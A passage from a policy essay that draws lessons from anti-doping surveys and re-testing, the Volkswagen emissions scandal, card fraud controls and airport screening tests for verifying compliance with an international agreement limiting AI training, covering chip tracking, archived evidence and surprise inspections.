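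The survey protected the athletes by randomizing which question they answered. Each athlete thought of a birthday, and its date determined whether they answered a harmless question about that birthday or a question about doping. The researchers never learned which question each athlete had answered.

They could still estimate how many had doped. Suppose a third of the athletes get the harmless question, to which half truthfully answer yes, and the other two-thirds get the doping question. If a share *d* of athletes have doped and everyone is honest, the overall share of yes answers is

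(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × *d*).

If 46% of all athletes say yes, *d* is about 44%.

Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the world championships had doped in the previous year, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5% of tests at the world championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

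The survey asked about a whole year, whereas a test shows what is in an athlete's body on one day, and some athletes may have stopped doping in time to test negative. Some may also have misunderstood the survey or answered carelessly. The figures therefore don't show that testers caught only about one doper in 90 at the world championships. In 2022 Andrea Petróczi and colleagues published lower estimates, based on a different indirect question asked at the same two events, but these were still well above the share of positive tests.

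Short detection windows explain part of the gap. If a drug leaves traces for 30 days, testers who visit on ten random days a year have a 58% chance of coming at least once while it is detectable. If the traces last only three days, the chance falls to 8%. Predictable visits would be even less effective, because the athlete could plan around them.

Top athletes therefore have to name a one-hour period each day and a place where testers can find them then. Testers may also turn up unannounced at other times. Three missed tests or failures to file this information within 12 months count as a violation, even if no test has found a drug. The rule allows for an honest mistake or two but prevents an athlete from avoiding every test.

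### Samples that keep for ten years

Laboratories freeze Olympic samples for up to ten years so they can re-test them with better methods. Officials caught nine athletes at the time of the 2012 London Games. The International Testing Agency later reported that re-testing 2,727 of the stored samples had revealed 73 more violations and led to athletes losing 31 medals. Many of the new cases involved steroids that chemists had learned to detect for much longer after use. The last of these cases did not end until 2022.

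About 2.7% of the re-tested samples showed violations, but officials had chosen many of those samples because they looked suspicious, so the rate for all samples may be lower. Re-testing still found about eight times as many violators as the original tests. Even an athlete who knows the current limits of detection cannot know what laboratories will be able to detect in ten years.

Stored samples are useful only if the violator cannot access them. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the Russian security service helped replace athletes' urine with clean samples collected earlier. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory, revealed this in 2016 after fleeing to the United States. Because of his disclosure, investigators knew to look for signs of tampering, and they found scratches on the sample bottles and salt levels in the urine that no healthy person could have.

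If AI inspectors kept old records to re-examine with better tools, rival governments should hold separate copies, since a violator that controlled the only archive could change it.

### Tests that Volkswagen could recognize

From late 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the government's laboratory test. The software turned on the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road. American regulators knew manufacturers might do this, because in 1998 they had reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with makers of truck engines over a similar deception. They nevertheless kept relying on a standard laboratory test for cars.

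The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned road tests of three diesel cars hoping to show that diesels could meet America's strict emissions limits. It was not looking for fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

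The researchers' initial contract was worth about $70,000. The resulting scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion and affected about 11 million cars worldwide. Outsiders with a small budget can evidently find a violation that regulators have missed for years, provided they measure something the violator has not prepared for. But the researchers could rent or borrow a Volkswagen. An independent group has no comparable access to a Chinese military data center and has to rely on what it can observe from outside.

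Confirming the violation after the road tests was also slow, taking 16 months even though regulators could buy the cars, test them as often as they liked and keep new models off the market. After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not work. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its new models. A large hidden cluster could finish several forbidden training runs in 16 months.

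Europe responded by adding road tests. The laboratory test had failed largely because it was always the same, so inspectors of declared AI data centers should vary what they measure and when. They should also have people the operator cannot influence do some of the measuring.

### Payment cards

Card companies probably come closest to controlling fraud while accepting that they will never eliminate it. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide losses to card fraud at $33.8 billion in 2023, or about 6.6 cents for every $100 spent. American merchants typically pay around 2% to accept a credit card, so the business can absorb these losses. A bank could reduce fraud by rejecting more payments, but it would also turn away honest customers.

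Banks quickly learn to detect card fraud because customers report unfamiliar charges, often within days. Each report gives the bank another example for its fraud detection software. A false alarm usually requires little more than a text message to the customer. Banks can therefore act on weak evidence and soon find out whether they were right.

Fraudsters still adapt to stronger controls. After American shops began to accept cards with chips, Visa reported that counterfeit card fraud at shops with the new terminals fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Much of the fraud moved online, where a thief needs only the card's details. European regulators later required stronger identity checks for many online payments. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud in the first half of 2023 was about 0.03% of card spending. The rate was roughly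 ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where those checks might not apply. States outside an AI agreement could create a similar gap in enforcement.

A hidden training run harms nobody until someone uses the model, so until then there is no victim to report it. This makes covert AI development more like doping and tax evasion, where violators can go unnoticed for years, than card fraud, where the cardholder can complain within weeks.

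### Learning from very few cases

An AI inspector might go ten years without finding a covert project and not know whether there were none or the inspections were poor. The telemetry experiment described earlier avoided this problem by having the researchers act as both evader and inspector. Governments could do the same on a larger scale by asking one team to set up a secret site and another to find it.

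In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary passengers rarely carry bombs, so the screeners' daily work had shown little about how often they would miss one.

Showing that a detection system is good takes many tests. If inspectors miss a share *m* of sites, their chance of finding all *n* test sites is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score.

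| Test sites, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A country might afford five or ten realistic exercises with large data centers, but hardly 299. It could run many more with small clusters, which are also the hardest for inspectors to detect. The exercises would still be easier for inspectors than the real task if the hiding team had to obey local laws and could not order the police to help. A poor result would be more informative than a perfect one, because it would reveal a weakness before a hostile government exploited it.

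### Losses that a system can absorb

The IRS and the card companies can stop expanding detection when catching one more cheat would cost more than it recovered. They deal with so many small cases that they can predict their total losses fairly well. This approach fails if one missed case could do more damage than all the others combined.

Occasional checks backed by a penalty would suit only some violations of an AI agreement. A model trained just past the MIRI draft's ceiling would be similar to models that already exist, so inspectors could treat that violation much as a tax authority treats an undeclared cash payment. They could not treat a cluster of a million chips this way if it might produce a superintelligence. With a low ceiling, enforcers can therefore safely miss many violations, as long as small violations remain far from dangerous.

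Late detection has limited value against a large AI project, because nobody could take back a superintelligence or a model that the violator had already copied. It is more useful against doping, where Olympic officials can take back a medal eight years later and give it to the athlete who came fourth, although that athlete will still have missed the podium ceremony.

Suppose inspectors re-examine old records once a year with better tools, and each review has a 30% chance of exposing a given project. A three-year project faces two reviews before it finishes, which together have a 51% chance of exposing it. A four-month project might finish before the first review. Stored evidence therefore helps mainly against slow projects, including ones that secretly collect chips for years before training begins.

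The risk of later discovery could also deter the people a covert project needs. A government that expects to gain decisive power may not care if archived evidence exposes the project in 2040, but its engineers and suppliers might care if they could face prosecution abroad after the project failed or the government fell. A chip distributor has much less to gain from superintelligence than its customer, so it may be easier to deter.

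### Supplier records and surprise checks

Of the methods used to control fraud, checking suppliers' records probably transfers best to AI. Chip buyers and sellers could file separate reports, and inspectors would compare them, as the IRS compares a tax return with an employer's form. Suppliers to chip factories could provide a further check, because a factory that hid a tenth of its output would still have to buy memory and other parts for those chips. All these companies would have more reason to report honestly if they could lose their licenses for lying.

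The reports would have to continue after a chip's first sale, with each later owner filing one, because the smuggling cases show that an honest sales record proves little once a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia has passed the chips on. Inspectors would also sometimes have to look at the hardware.

A stronger measure could be modeled on tax withholding, in which an employer sends a worker's tax to the government before paying the wages, instead of relying on the worker to pay it later. Proposals to track new chips from the factory into monitored data centers would work similarly, because buyers would never have unsupervised possession of the chips.

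Unannounced checks carry over less well from sport to AI. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the order. Operators could hardly empty a building of 10,000 chips in that time, but they could stop a forbidden training run in seconds and start a legal one. Checks on how declared chips are being used therefore have to come without warning, which in practice requires resident inspectors or always-on sensors. Inspectors would also have to find a hidden data center before they could check it, whereas anti-doping testers already know where athletes live.
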